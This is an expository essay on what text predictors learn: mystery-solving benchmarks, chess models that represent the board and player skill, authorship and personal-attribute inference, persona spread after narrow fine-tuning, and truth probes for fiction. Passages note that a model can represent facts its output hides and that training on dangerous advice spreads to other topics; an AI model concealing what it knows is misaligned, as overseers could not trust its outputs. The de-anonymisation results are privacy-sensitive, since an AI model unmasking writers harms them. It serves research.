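Coherence is how many bits the clues have lowered the brilliant reader's expected loss by. Surprise is how many bits higher the other reader's expected loss is than that of someone with no information. The gap is the difference between the clues' effects on the two readers' expected losses.

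Suppose each novel in a set has four suspects, so a reader with no information has a loss of 2 bits on the culprit's name. Just before the revelation, the brilliant reader's average loss is 0.5 bits, so the clues have reduced it by 1.5 bits. The gullible reader's average loss is 4 bits, equivalent to giving the real culprit a probability of one in sixteen. The clues have misled this reader by 2 bits, and the gap between the two readers is 3.5 bits. If the gullible reader interpreted the clues as well as the brilliant one, the gap would be zero and the clues would help both readers by 1.5 bits.

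Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926) creates a very large gap between the guesses of gullible and brilliant readers. Its narrator, Dr Sheppard, is the victim's neighbour and helps Poirot investigate. Suspicion falls on the victim's stepson, Ralph Paton, who needs money, has married in secret and disappears after the murder. The murderer is Sheppard, who used a dictaphone to give himself a false alibi. The clues include a moved chair, which indicates where he hid the machine, and careful evasions in his own account. A gullible reader trusts Sheppard and accepts the alibi, while a brilliant reader suspects him more with each clue.

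A reader can enjoy both the surprise and the coherence by first reading without knowing the ending and then looking back with the solution in mind. Wagner and colleagues use the term "hindsight gap" for how much better the reader interprets the clues after learning the solution. They warn that hindsight can also make an unfair ending seem to have been solvable.

A text predictor has to give its probabilities before the culprit's name appears, so training pushes it to see through Christie's misdirection. Genre conventions can also mislead it. A model trained only on earlier detective stories would probably have assigned Sheppard a low probability of guilt, because the detective's helpful companion was usually innocent. A model trained today would name Sheppard easily, but perhaps only because so many people have written about the twist.

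### Betting against the obvious suspect

Suppose a novel has two suspects, A and B, and the clues, taken at face value, give A a 0.8 probability of being guilty. But in this genre the obvious suspect is guilty in only one novel in ten. A predictor that has learned this pattern gives B a probability of 0.9. Over many such novels, its average loss on the culprit's name is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for giving each suspect a probability of 0.5 and 2.12 bits for taking the clues at face value.

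This predictor can name B as the murderer without working out how B did it or picking up any clue that points to B. It has to follow the plot well enough to recognise that A looks guilty, but then it only has to predict that A is innocent.

The same trick is nearly useless when there are more suspects. With five, the predictor gives A a probability of 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.9 equally among the other four, giving each 0.225. Its average loss is then 2.27 bits, hardly better than the 2.32 bits from guessing uniformly. To do well, it needs more specific conventions, such as suspecting the helpful friend with a perfect alibi, or it needs to use the clues. Reliable success with many suspects is therefore better evidence that a model is solving the crime than success with two.

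Wagner and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much a reader can gain from knowing how stories are written. They had language models write 25-paragraph mysteries, each with a culprit and a misleading suspect. Twenty people read some of the stories and chose among four suspects after every paragraph. OpenAI's o3-mini played a gullible reader, told to treat the events as real and ignore what would interest a writer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played an experienced reader, told how the stories had been written, including that the clues would point to the wrong person until the end.

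On five stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro, people chose the culprit 21 percentage points more often than the gullible reader, and the experienced reader chose the culprit 40 points more often than the gullible reader, even without seeing other stories by the same model. The experienced reader was also reading the clues and was a different model from the gullible reader, so knowledge of the conventions may explain only part of its lead. It did worse than the gullible reader on stories by some other models.

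A writer's habits can make the culprit predictable without any clues. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the culprit the name Blackwood in nine out of ten stories. A predictor could learn to favour that name without understanding any of the plots.

Human results on published stories are also hard to interpret. People beat the gullible reader by about 33 percentage points on five Poirot stories but by only 7 on six Sherlock Holmes stories. Christie's clues may reward careful reading more than Arthur Conan Doyle's do, or people may have learned to distrust Christie's obvious suspects.

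On Conan Doyle's "The Man with the Twisted Lip", people did worse than the gullible reader. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people expected a twist and dismissed the obvious suspect, the beggar Hugh Boone. But the story is a poor test of this explanation, because Boone turns out to be the supposed victim, Neville St. Clair, in disguise. The experiment counted Boone as the right answer and St. Clair as a wrong one, so a reader who solved the mystery could have been marked wrong.

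### Tests that contain the answer

Researchers were testing language models on detective puzzles when Sutskever gave his example. True Detective, a 2023 benchmark by Maksym Del and Mark Fishel, used 191 puzzles of about 1,200 words from an online platform. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) reports that people got between 40% and 60% right and GPT-4 got 38%. Because the puzzles were online, models might have seen some of them during training. People also did better than GPT-4 on DetectBench, which used much shorter scenarios. They scored 74%, and GPT-4 scored 62% with a specially designed prompt.

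These results are now mainly of historical interest, since models have improved a great deal. DetectBench also scored finding the relevant evidence separately from answering correctly, which showed that some models found the evidence and still gave the wrong answer.

Gupta (2025) set out to test Sutskever's idea directly in *WHODUNIT*, and cites Sutskever's conversation with Huang as the inspiration. The benchmark uses out-of-copyright mystery novels and short stories by authors such as Christie, Conan Doyle and Dorothy L. Sayers. A model reads a story and names the culprit. Gupta ran each test ten times and took the most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and the smaller GPT-4o mini 74.1%.

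However, the models named the culprit after reading the story, and Gupta does not mention removing the ending. The sample texts include the passages where Holmes reveals the solution. WHODUNIT therefore appears to test whether a model can find and remember the answer in a long text, rather than predict the name before the detective says it.

The labels are also a problem. In "Silver Blaze", Holmes reveals that the murderer is a horse, which killed the trainer John Straker in self-defence. Gupta lists Straker as the culprit, presumably because he had meant to harm the horse. A model that understood the ending and answered "the horse" would be marked wrong.

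Gupta acknowledges that models have probably memorised many of the culprits, from the stories themselves or from notes about them. To test for this, he swapped the characters' names within a story or replaced them with names from Harry Potter, Hollywood or Bollywood. Accuracy was highest with the original names and fell noticeably when he swapped names within a story. Leelawat and Griffin put the drop from substituting names at about 1 to 3% and take it as a sign that GPT-4o had seen the original stories.

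A small fall in accuracy after the characters are renamed doesn't show that the model solved the remaining mysteries by reasoning. If the revelation is still in the text, the model can read the new name there. Even if the ending is removed, the model may recognise a famous plot despite the new names. For example, if a village doctor narrates the murder of a rich neighbour and a dictaphone goes missing, the model could recognise the story and give the doctor's new name.

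### New cases

Leelawat and Griffin avoided both problems by using a tabletop detective game, Watson & Holmes. Its publisher doesn't distribute the cases digitally, because players can enjoy each one only once, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The models also never saw the solutions. The researchers used 11 cases with 37 questions in total. A case averages about 2,900 words and consists of an introduction and about 15 locations, each with a short text that may contain clues.

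The solver answers the questions after reading the introduction and again after visiting each location. An automatic grader gives each answer between 0 and 3 points. The overall score is the average of the final score and the mean score along the way, so it rewards solving a case early. Nobody can answer most of the questions from the introduction alone, so the highest achievable score is less than 3, though it is at least 2.45.

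The questions are open-ended, which makes it harder to succeed by knowing the genre. In the game's practice case, for example, one question is exactly how a man died, and knowing that the obvious suspect is usually innocent wouldn't help answer it. The solver has to combine foam around his mouth, a puncture wound, a recent purchase of strychnine and the fact that strychnine tastes too bitter to swallow unnoticed, and conclude that somebody injected him with it.

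| Solver | Overall score | Estimated percentile among people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 15 |
| Average of five people | 1.43 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.45 | 53 |
| Best of five people | 1.80 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 2.10 | 98 |
| o3-pro | 2.14 | 99 |

Over nine months of 2025, the best models rose from the lower quartile of people to about the top 5%. These percentiles are rough because the comparison group was five computer science students at University College London. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5, which accounts for this and for the small number of questions, runs from the 86th percentile to the 100th. The interval for GPT-4.1 runs from 0 to the 91st, which is too wide to be informative. But GPT-5 and o3-pro also scored well above the best of the five students, a comparison that doesn't depend on estimating percentiles. Leelawat and Griffin expected the best models to reach the top of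 the scale by the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

GPT-5 was already ahead of the average person after the introduction, before visiting any location. Its lead at that point was larger on questions that required generalising from experience. Leelawat and Griffin describe its answers as bold leaps based on several slight clues that people easily miss. But familiarity with Victorian detective stories would also help most when there is little evidence, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Familiarity alone is a weaker explanation for GPT-5's high final scores, because full marks required all the details of the solution.

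Models did worse relative to people as the cases became longer, and even the longest had only about 4,000 words. A detective novel is many times longer, so success at the game doesn't guarantee success at Sutskever's task.

*WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026), a more recent test, produced a striking failure. It used original Chinese mysteries in which a professional author had planted clues and then disguised them. Models had to identify the key sentences and the people involved in the murder. In one story, a man limps on his left leg after a fight and walks with a crutch under his left arm. Someone with a real injury would normally hold the crutch on the other side. The man is faking, but the author never points this out, and the fight gives readers an innocent explanation for the crutch.

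Zou and Xu ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five times each on this story. In 31 of the 37 runs they could score, the models accused the same innocent characters. The models chose one incriminating sentence 25 times and never chose the sentence next to it, which cleared the suspect. Like Wagner and colleagues' gullible reader, they neither solved the case nor guessed that the obvious suspects were innocent.

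This is only one story, and without results from people, we can't tell whether most readers would make the same mistake. The instructions also matter, because Zou and Xu asked who had taken part in the murder, not how a novelist would end the story. A model may know the conventions of mysteries well but not use them when asked to investigate.

### Predicting one word and reasoning at length

About half of the improvement Leelawat and Griffin measured came with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train these models, which include GPT-5 and o3-pro, partly by reinforcement learning. Their success shows that systems built on text prediction can solve new cases, but not that a base model could do so in the single prediction Sutskever described.

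Sutskever allowed for this difference. When Huang asked him about reasoning, he replied that asking a network to "think out loud" had proved extremely effective, and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network could go without it. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length by default, is closer to his example and did about as well as the average person. Asking it to discuss the case before answering raised its score from 1.45 to 1.60, but Leelawat and Griffin consider differences below 0.17 too small to be meaningful. GPT-4.1 was also trained further to be an assistant, so even its results are indirect evidence about base models.

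A base model can spread the work of solving the crime over the whole novel, because it computes internal states at every token and can use them in later predictions. It could register that a chair has been moved, for example, and use this hundreds of pages later to predict the culprit's name, if its input is long enough to include both passages. But it can't write down a theory, find a contradiction and start again before predicting the name, as a reasoning model can.

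Many fictional detectives explain their reasoning before they name the culprit, so a model can sometimes predict the name without solving the mystery itself. If Poirot has just told the suspects that the murderer is left-handed, had a key to the study and was in the garden at nine, the model only has to remember who fits. A correct guess is much more impressive if the text stops before the explanation.

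### How little one name matters to the average loss

The name of the culprit contributes almost nothing to a model's average loss. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and a model raises its probability for the right name from 0.2 to 0.8. This saves 2 bits, or 0.00002 bits per token. If the model also got better at predicting punctuation and common phrases, and this lowered its average loss by 0.01 bits per token, it would save 1,000 bits, 500 times as much. We therefore can't tell from a lower average loss whether a model has become better at identifying culprits.

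Working out the culprit helps a model predict more than the culprit's name. Sheppard's guilt affects what he writes long before Poirot accuses him, because he has to describe the evening of the murder without mentioning what he did. A model that suspected him could predict his evasions a little better. Keeping track of who knew what, and when, also helps to predict court reports, histories and most other novels.

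The best way to measure whether training has produced this skill is to test a model's prediction of the culprit's name. Researchers could stop a novel just before the detective names the culprit, record the probability that a base model gives to each suspect, and compare models on that word alone. WHODUNIT and the Watson & Holmes experiment instead asked assistant models to write an answer.

### Changing the clues

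A decisive test would use unpublished mysteries, each written in two versions with different clues but the same conventions. The characters would have the same jobs, personalities and apparent motives in both, appear in the same order and receive the same amount of attention. Only a few details, such as which arm holds a crutch or when a clock stopped, would change to make a different person guilty. Both versions would end just before the detective names the murderer and explains the solution.

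A predictor that used the clues would change each suspect's probability between the two versions, while one that relied only on conventions would not. Suppose the conventions favour B over A by 9 to 1. The clues, properly interpreted, favour B by 20 to 1 in the original version and A by 20 to 1 in the altered one. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, their odds multiply.

| Predictor | Probability of B, original clues | Probability of B, altered clues |
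|---|---|---|
| Uses only conventions | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Uses only clues | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Uses both | 0.99 | 0.31 |

All three predictors correctly pick B in the original version, so researchers need the altered version to tell them apart. There, the predictor that uses both clues and genre conventions is still influenced by the conventions, but its odds for B fall by a factor of 400, exactly as much as those of the predictor that uses only clues. The conventions affect both versions equally, so they cancel out when researchers compare the odds between versions.

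The test would need several controls. Any change to a text might shift a model's predictions a little, so the author should also make changes of the same size to details unrelated to the crime. Researchers should assign the characters' names at random and include stories in which the obvious suspect is guilty. Careful human readers should confirm that the clues in each version identify the culprit. The stories must stay unpublished until testing ends. Zou and Xu's second mystery had been online as a game for nine days before they tested the models on it.

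Zou and Xu propose a similar experiment but have not yet run it. They would alter the key evidence so that the answer changes. They also plan to mark the key sentences for the model. If a model then names the right person, it probably overlooked the clues before. If it still fails, it may be unable to work out what the clues mean.

Running the test on both a base model and a reasoning model would show how much the results depend on thinking at length. If the base model's probabilities followed the clues, knowledge of how authors write mysteries could not fully explain the result. The story about the crutch leaves out which arm an injured man should use, so a model would need to have learned something about how people walk to draw the right conclusion.

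## What text predictors infer about the writer

A model that names the culprit in a mystery novel may have relied on details of the crime or on the novelist's habits, and the novel comes with no exact record of either. Chess has both kinds of record, because the moves of a game determine the position of every piece and chess websites publish a rating of each player's skill. Researchers can therefore train a language model on written games and separately check what it represents about the board and the players.

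Many studies of what models infer about writers examine only the model's behaviour, such as whether it correctly guesses an author's age. Others use probes to find information about the writer in the model's internal states, and some also change those states to test whether the model uses that information.

### Chess players

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small networks only to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", using 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks received no rules, no picture of the board and no player ratings. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because all 100 games in a sample it played had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn.

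Linear probes classified each square of the chessboard as empty or occupied by one of the twelve kinds of piece with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network with random parameters. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network.

Karvonen then changed the network's internal states without changing the text of the game. In one experiment, he took a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the network's internal board. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%.

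In the other experiment, he averaged the network's internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages as the network played. The table shows its win rate against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish.

| Starting position | No change | Skill signal raised | Skill signal lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
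| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like one played by terrible players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network apparently predicted that the bad play would continue. Raising the skill signal restored much of the network's strength, so a good part of its weakness came from its estimate of the players' skill rather than an inability to find better moves.

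The network therefore has and uses both a world model and a writer model. The evidence for the writer model is less certain. Strong and weak players reach different positions by the middle of a game, so the difference between their averages may reflect typical boards as well as skill.

### Blunders by a network that represents the threat

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a network's world model when the network predicts a weak player. They used Maia-2, which predicts human chess moves, including mistakes. Maia-2 receives the position and the players' ratings as input, so it doesn't have to infer either. They chose more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest skill setting and the best move at higher ones.

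Probes trained on the chess model Maia-2 detected 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with an average accuracy close to 96% at all eleven skill settings. The model's representation of these concepts hardly changed across the settings, but the share of positions in which it chose the best move rose from 14% to 89%.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which converts internal states into moves. At the lowest settings, this raised the share of best moves from 14% to 83%. The earlier layers were unchanged, so the states behind the blunders must have contained most of what the network needed to find the best move. But some of the gain came from the new training. The researchers trained a separate final layer for each concept, and these layers lost much of their advantage on positions involving other concepts. Without any retraining, strengthening internal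 features related to the concept raised the share to 43%, compared with 16% for strengthening random features.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a predictor may represent facts that its output doesn't reveal. Maia-2 does this when it represents a threat and predicts that a novice will overlook it.

### Why chess is easier than prose

The moves of a chess game fully determine the position, so each record is consistent with only one board. The record also can't be false, because the moves are themselves the events. Both players see the whole board, so their beliefs about where the pieces stand are almost always true. A single number captures most of the difference between strong and weak players.

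A prose account such as a diary leaves out most of what happened, its writer may be mistaken or dishonest, and no published rating measures how observant or honest she is. Researchers who want to train a probe to detect these qualities first have to find reliable labels.

### Age, place and occupation

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether language models could infer personal facts from ordinary posts, using 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. In one of the paper's illustrations, a commuter complains about waiting for "a hook turn" at a junction, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. GPT-4's first guess was right for 86% of locations, 78% of ages, 72% of occupations and 63% of incomes.

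These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, because the researchers labelled the profiles by reading the comments rather than asking the writers. They could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the harder cases. The same accuracy is more impressive for location, which the models had to name freely, than for an attribute with only a few options.

Some of the comments stated the facts outright, so the researchers used a commercial tool to remove places, ages, dates and similar details. GPT-4 still got about 55% of the locations right, presumably from regional slang and indirect references. The study measured only behaviour, and GPT-4 had already been trained as an assistant, using more than text prediction.

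In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for inferences about the user inside three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each assistant multiple-choice questions about 13 of the user's attributes, such as education, gender and continent. They then compressed the assistant's internal state into 128 numbers. Probes could recover the assistant's answers from these numbers nearly as well as from the full state.

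Changing these numbers also changed the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting them towards a different value of an attribute changed 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 13% for a random shift of the same size. In ordinary conversation, the assistant recommended cheaper travel when the researchers lowered the user's inferred income. The information can therefore be read from the model and is used by it, but the model doesn't store each attribute separately, since the same shifts also changed 37% of its answers about other attributes.

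Holmov and colleagues also showed how a probe can mislead. They trained some probes on conversations that opened with an explicit statement of the user attribute. These probes had evidently learned to detect the statement, because they scored 0.98 or 0.99 (1 is perfect) on similar conversations but only about 0.4 on natural ones, where the assistant had to infer the attribute.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

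A model's answers can also understate what it represents about a writer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave German texts written by people or AI to six base models and their assistant versions. Probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. Assistant training made the answers worse on average.

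Simple word counts also separated the human texts from the AI texts, so the networks may have represented only surface features. Under the conditions that Li and colleagues set, such a representation wouldn't count as learned. The information could still have been useful for prediction despite the wrong answers, because a base model might continue an AI-written text in an AI's style yet incorrectly answer a question about the text's author.

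### Recognising individual writers

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave much larger models the harder task of naming a text's author without web access, writing samples for comparison or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Picking one of the 3,342 reviewers at random would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. The model also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

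Knowing who works on a subject explains part of this success. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, to name two people working on the problem addressed in each of 34 new research papers. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases when given only a few keywords, and in 53% when given the title and abstract. When asked to identify an author from the full text, it succeeded in 76% of cases. The full text contains more of the writer's style, but also more technical detail and sometimes references to the writer's own work. In a set of published journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the others.

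Style matters as well. When another model rewrote a set of private reviews to disguise the style while keeping the content, two models' accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%.

Recognition depended heavily on how familiar the writer was. Fable 5.2 named none of the conference reviewers whose names it rated as completely unfamiliar and 76% of those it rated as most familiar. On Reddit, it recognised the writers of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by people who hadn't posted there. Yudkowsky's imagined listener, who predicts "mongo" after reading everything the speaker ever posted, needs this kind of memory of one person, whereas guessing a stranger's age or home city requires inferences that also apply to people whose writing the model has never seen.

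All these results show the models' behaviour, and the models' explanations are weak evidence of how they reached their answers. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it contained a date before the first language models. Yet when Desai and colleagues replaced every year mentioned in 190 documents with 2026, its judgments changed no more than when they repeated the question.

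In another test, closer to prediction, Opus 5.5 received only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and wrote two comments in that person's style. It later attributed at least one imitation to the right person for 45% of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. What the model has learned about a writer therefore affects the text it produces, though the same model was the only judge of the likeness.

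Smaller models and shorter texts give weaker results. *AuthBench* (2026), a test covering several languages, genres and lengths, found that representing authorship is "still far from solved", especially for short documents. Identifying an author is easier with a short list of candidates. According to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a method using Llama3-70B picked the right author from ten candidates about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

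Ordinary training treats separate texts by the same person as unrelated, so it may leave some information about the writer unused. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) gave 8-billion-parameter models each author's earlier writing during training and improved their performance on several tasks.

### From a few examples to a kind of speaker

A model can also learn about a kind of speaker without recognising any individual. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. If a model infers a persona from a few examples, training it on narrow data can affect its behaviour broadly.

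In an invented example, a predictor assigns a 1% probability to the writer being a reckless adviser and 99% to the writer being a careful one. The reckless adviser gives dangerous medical advice half the time and the careful one 1% of the time, so each dangerous answer multiplies the odds that the writer is reckless by 50. The probability rises to about 34% after one dangerous answer and about 96% after two. The predictor should then predict reckless advice about sport as well, although the text so far contains none.

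Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, changes a network's parameters and needn't follow this calculation. But *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a similar spread in five models. Training them to show a persona in one subject, such as medicine, also made it appear in another, such as sport. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed approximately the same line across models and training methods:

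probit(rate in the new subject) = a + b × probit(rate in the training subject).

The probit function converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The regularity is consistent with the models shifting towards a kind of speaker. But this evidence is only behavioural, and the models might instead have learned a habit that applies to any request for advice.

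Measurements of internal states make the first explanation more plausible. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned models under different opening instructions, each of which produced its own persona. The effects of fine-tuning spread more widely when the model represented that persona internally as closer to its default one. Training that moved a persona closer to the default also made the effects of later fine-tuning spread further.

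Representations of character appear early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for four character traits in the internal states of the base model OLMo-3 after 0.22% of its initial training. These directions could still steer the same traits in the finished assistants. Text prediction therefore produced representations of character that the models use, long before anyone trained them to have a character of their own.

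### Whether a writer model replaces a world model

There is strong evidence that text predictors model writers, and it suggests that they do so in addition to modelling the world. Karvonen's chess network models both, and each model affects its moves separately.

Inferring facts about a writer often requires knowledge of the world. To recognise a weak chess player from a move, a reader might need to see that the move loses a queen. Similarly, a reader who knows that drivers make hook turns in Melbourne can infer that someone complaining about one is probably there. But some cues don't require such knowledge. Weak players may favour certain openings, and a network could link a Reddit user's favourite phrases to a username without understanding the comments.

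Researchers could test which kind of cue the chess network uses to estimate a player's skill by erasing a defending piece from its internal board just as the player makes a sound move, so that the move looks like a blunder. If the skill estimate then fell, that would show it depends on the network's model of the board. Such a dependence is possible because the board is easiest to read from the network's middle and later layers, and the player's skill is easiest to read from the last layer.

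The results support a weaker version of the claim, that a predictor's output imitates the writer even when its internal states contain better information. Anyone who judged Maia-2's model of the board by the moves it predicts for a novice would underestimate it.

A network trained on ordinary prose could learn about both the writers and their world and still represent the writers' false beliefs about their situation in the same way as the truth. Chess games can't be used to test this, because the players can see the board. Andreas's artificial encyclopedia can't either, because it contained no facts for its authors to be wrong about.

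## How text predictors separate fiction from fact

People write about the world they share, but they also invent others. The text that models learn from includes novels, myths, game guides and jokes as well as news reports and textbooks, and log loss is computed the same way for all of it. Failing to predict Sherlock Holmes's address can add as much to a model's loss as failing to predict the prime minister's.

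Training rewards a model for telling fiction from fact, because fictional and factual passages continue differently. Suppose a passage about a quiet morning in London has a 70% probability of being a news report and a 30% probability of being the start of a novel. The next word is "dragon" in one of every 100,000 such reports and one of every 100 such novels. If "dragon" does come next, the probability that the passage comes from a novel rises to about 99.8%, and a good predictor should then assign a higher probability to a mention of fire than to a police statement.

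Most passages contain nothing obviously fantastical, and no feature of style or grammar reliably marks fiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019), every supposed mark of factual writing, such as footnotes, also appears in some work of fiction, and the supposed marks of fiction likewise appear in factual works. The philosopher John Searle concluded that the author's intentions make a text fiction, not anything in the text itself. In 1980 the *Washington Post* published Janet Cooke's "Jimmy's World", a largely made-up article that won a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. A predictor given only the article might well treat it as an ordinary report, but one that had also learned from later accounts of the case could treat it as an invention.

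A predictor can estimate how likely a text is to be fiction without having a definition of fiction. The philosopher Stacie Friend regards fiction and non-fiction as broad genres, each with typical features that count towards membership without guaranteeing it. A model can weigh these features in a similar way. It can also learn that Sherlock Holmes is a fictional character from encyclopedias and reviews that say so.

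To predict a novel well, a model has to recognise that it is fiction and work out how much of the real world carries over into it. A text's genre doesn't determine which of its sentences are false. Historical novels usually get much of their setting right, and a physics textbook can contain mistakes without being fiction.

### What is true in a story

It is true in the Holmes stories that Holmes has two nostrils, even if Conan Doyle never mentions them. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in Fiction*, accounts for such unstated truths by treating storytelling as a pretence in which the storyteller claims to report known facts. On this account, a statement is true in a story if it holds in the right possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) where somebody tells the same story as known fact. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, distinguishes three versions of the account, which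 differ in which worlds count.

Analysis 0 counts every world in which somebody tells the story as known fact. This adds very little to what the text states, because those worlds differ on details the text leaves open. In some of them, for example, Holmes has only one nostril.

Analysis 1 considers only the worlds that differ least from ours, so real-world facts settle whatever the story leaves open. Holmes then takes longer to walk from Baker Street to Waterloo than to Paddington, as he would in the real London. But this makes too much true in the stories. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, he has that many in the Holmes stories too. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached the victim by climbing down a bell-rope. Many readers think Conan Doyle had in mind a Russell's viper, which can't climb ropes, so on this analysis Holmes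 got the case wrong.

Analysis 2 replaces reality with the beliefs that nearly everyone in the author's community held and knew that others held. Conan Doyle's readers accepted the climbing snake, so Holmes was right. Nobody had a belief about the exact number of Napoleon's hairs, so no exact number is true in the stories. But Analysis 2 also makes it true in any Victorian novel that takes no position on the matter that God exists, because Victorian England was openly religious.

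Lewis thought that each version captured how some readers talk about fiction. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis 1983), he added that readers combine what they learn from several stories. For example, a dragon called Scrulch breathes fire, even if fire never comes up in his own story, because dragons in other stories breathe it.

### Predicting a story set in London

A predictor of fiction also needs background knowledge of the real world. If Holmes hurries from Baker Street to catch a train to the west of England, "Paddington" is a likely next word, and a model can learn this from railway timetables as well as from novels. Facts about human anatomy and November weather also hold in the story. A model that had to learn the world of each novel from that novel alone would have far too little text.

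But the model has to predict what the author will write, which can differ from what is true in the story. A model that relied only on the facts about snakes would give the bell-rope too low a probability. A model will therefore predict better if it uses something closer to Analysis 2, but replaces the community's beliefs with the author's own and adds the conventions of similar stories.

Authors also contradict themselves. Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Lewis first suggested counting as true only what holds in every consistent version of the stories, which leaves the wound in no particular place. He later preferred to count whatever holds in at least one version. On that view, it is true that Watson has a wound in his shoulder and that he has one in his leg, but not that he has both, since he has only one wound. A text predictor can do much the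 same by giving "shoulder" a high probability in one context and "leg" in another.

Lewis points out that readers can also learn about the world from fiction, because they and the author may have an understanding that the story won't depart from the truth on general matters. He warns that they can learn errors this way too, because the author may be mistaken or dishonest. A model that gets some of its information about London from novels can likewise learn both facts and errors.

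### The map of Middle-earth

A model could learn the geography of places that don't exist from novels. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) found that which cities occur together in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. Louwerse and Zwaan had found the same for American cities in newspapers.

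Louwerse and Benesh also asked people to estimate where the cities were. People who had read Tolkien's texts and people who had memorised a map gave very similar answers. The estimates computed from word patterns matched the readers' answers better than the map-learners', which suggests that readers may pick up some of the same patterns.

The method works for both kinds of city because writers tend to mention nearby places together, whether or not the places exist. In a later study in *Grounding the ungrounded*, researchers took 50 American cities and found the places with known coordinates that were most strongly associated with each city in text. They estimated each city's location by averaging the positions of these places, leaving out distant ones. The estimates correlated with the true locations at 0.78 to 0.91, depending on how many places they used. The same calculation would produce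 coordinates for an invented town between Cleveland and Toledo, given enough text about it.

Recovering a map from text is therefore not enough to show that a system is in contact with reality. The newspaper map describes America because journalists wrote about real cities, but the map alone isn't evidence that they did. The Middle-earth result still supports the claim that text preserves spatial structure, because Tolkien's story has a definite geography and the method recovered some of it.

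A system that didn't separate real places from fictional ones might put Tolkien's cities on the real globe. *World Properties without World Models* identifies some of the words that allow a probe to locate real places from static embeddings. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "centred", and names of western places to words for American universities and cities. Individual words correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. A probe that relied on such associations might place Rivendell nearer to London than to Los Angeles simply because Tolkien used British spelling. A model that separates fiction from fact should also represent, somewhere in its internal states, that Rivendell isn't a real place.

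### How truth probes treat invented statements

Researchers have looked for a general signal of truth in language models by training probes on true and false statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence that language models represent truth along a direction in their internal states, and that in larger models this direction applies to more varied statements. They also noted that some earlier probes might have detected features that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

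A probe with only two answers must classify "Holmes lived in Baker Street" as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore developed a probe with a third answer, "neither". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, applied it to 21 models, including base models and assistants. The statements they tested were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some came from existing fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Others used newly invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

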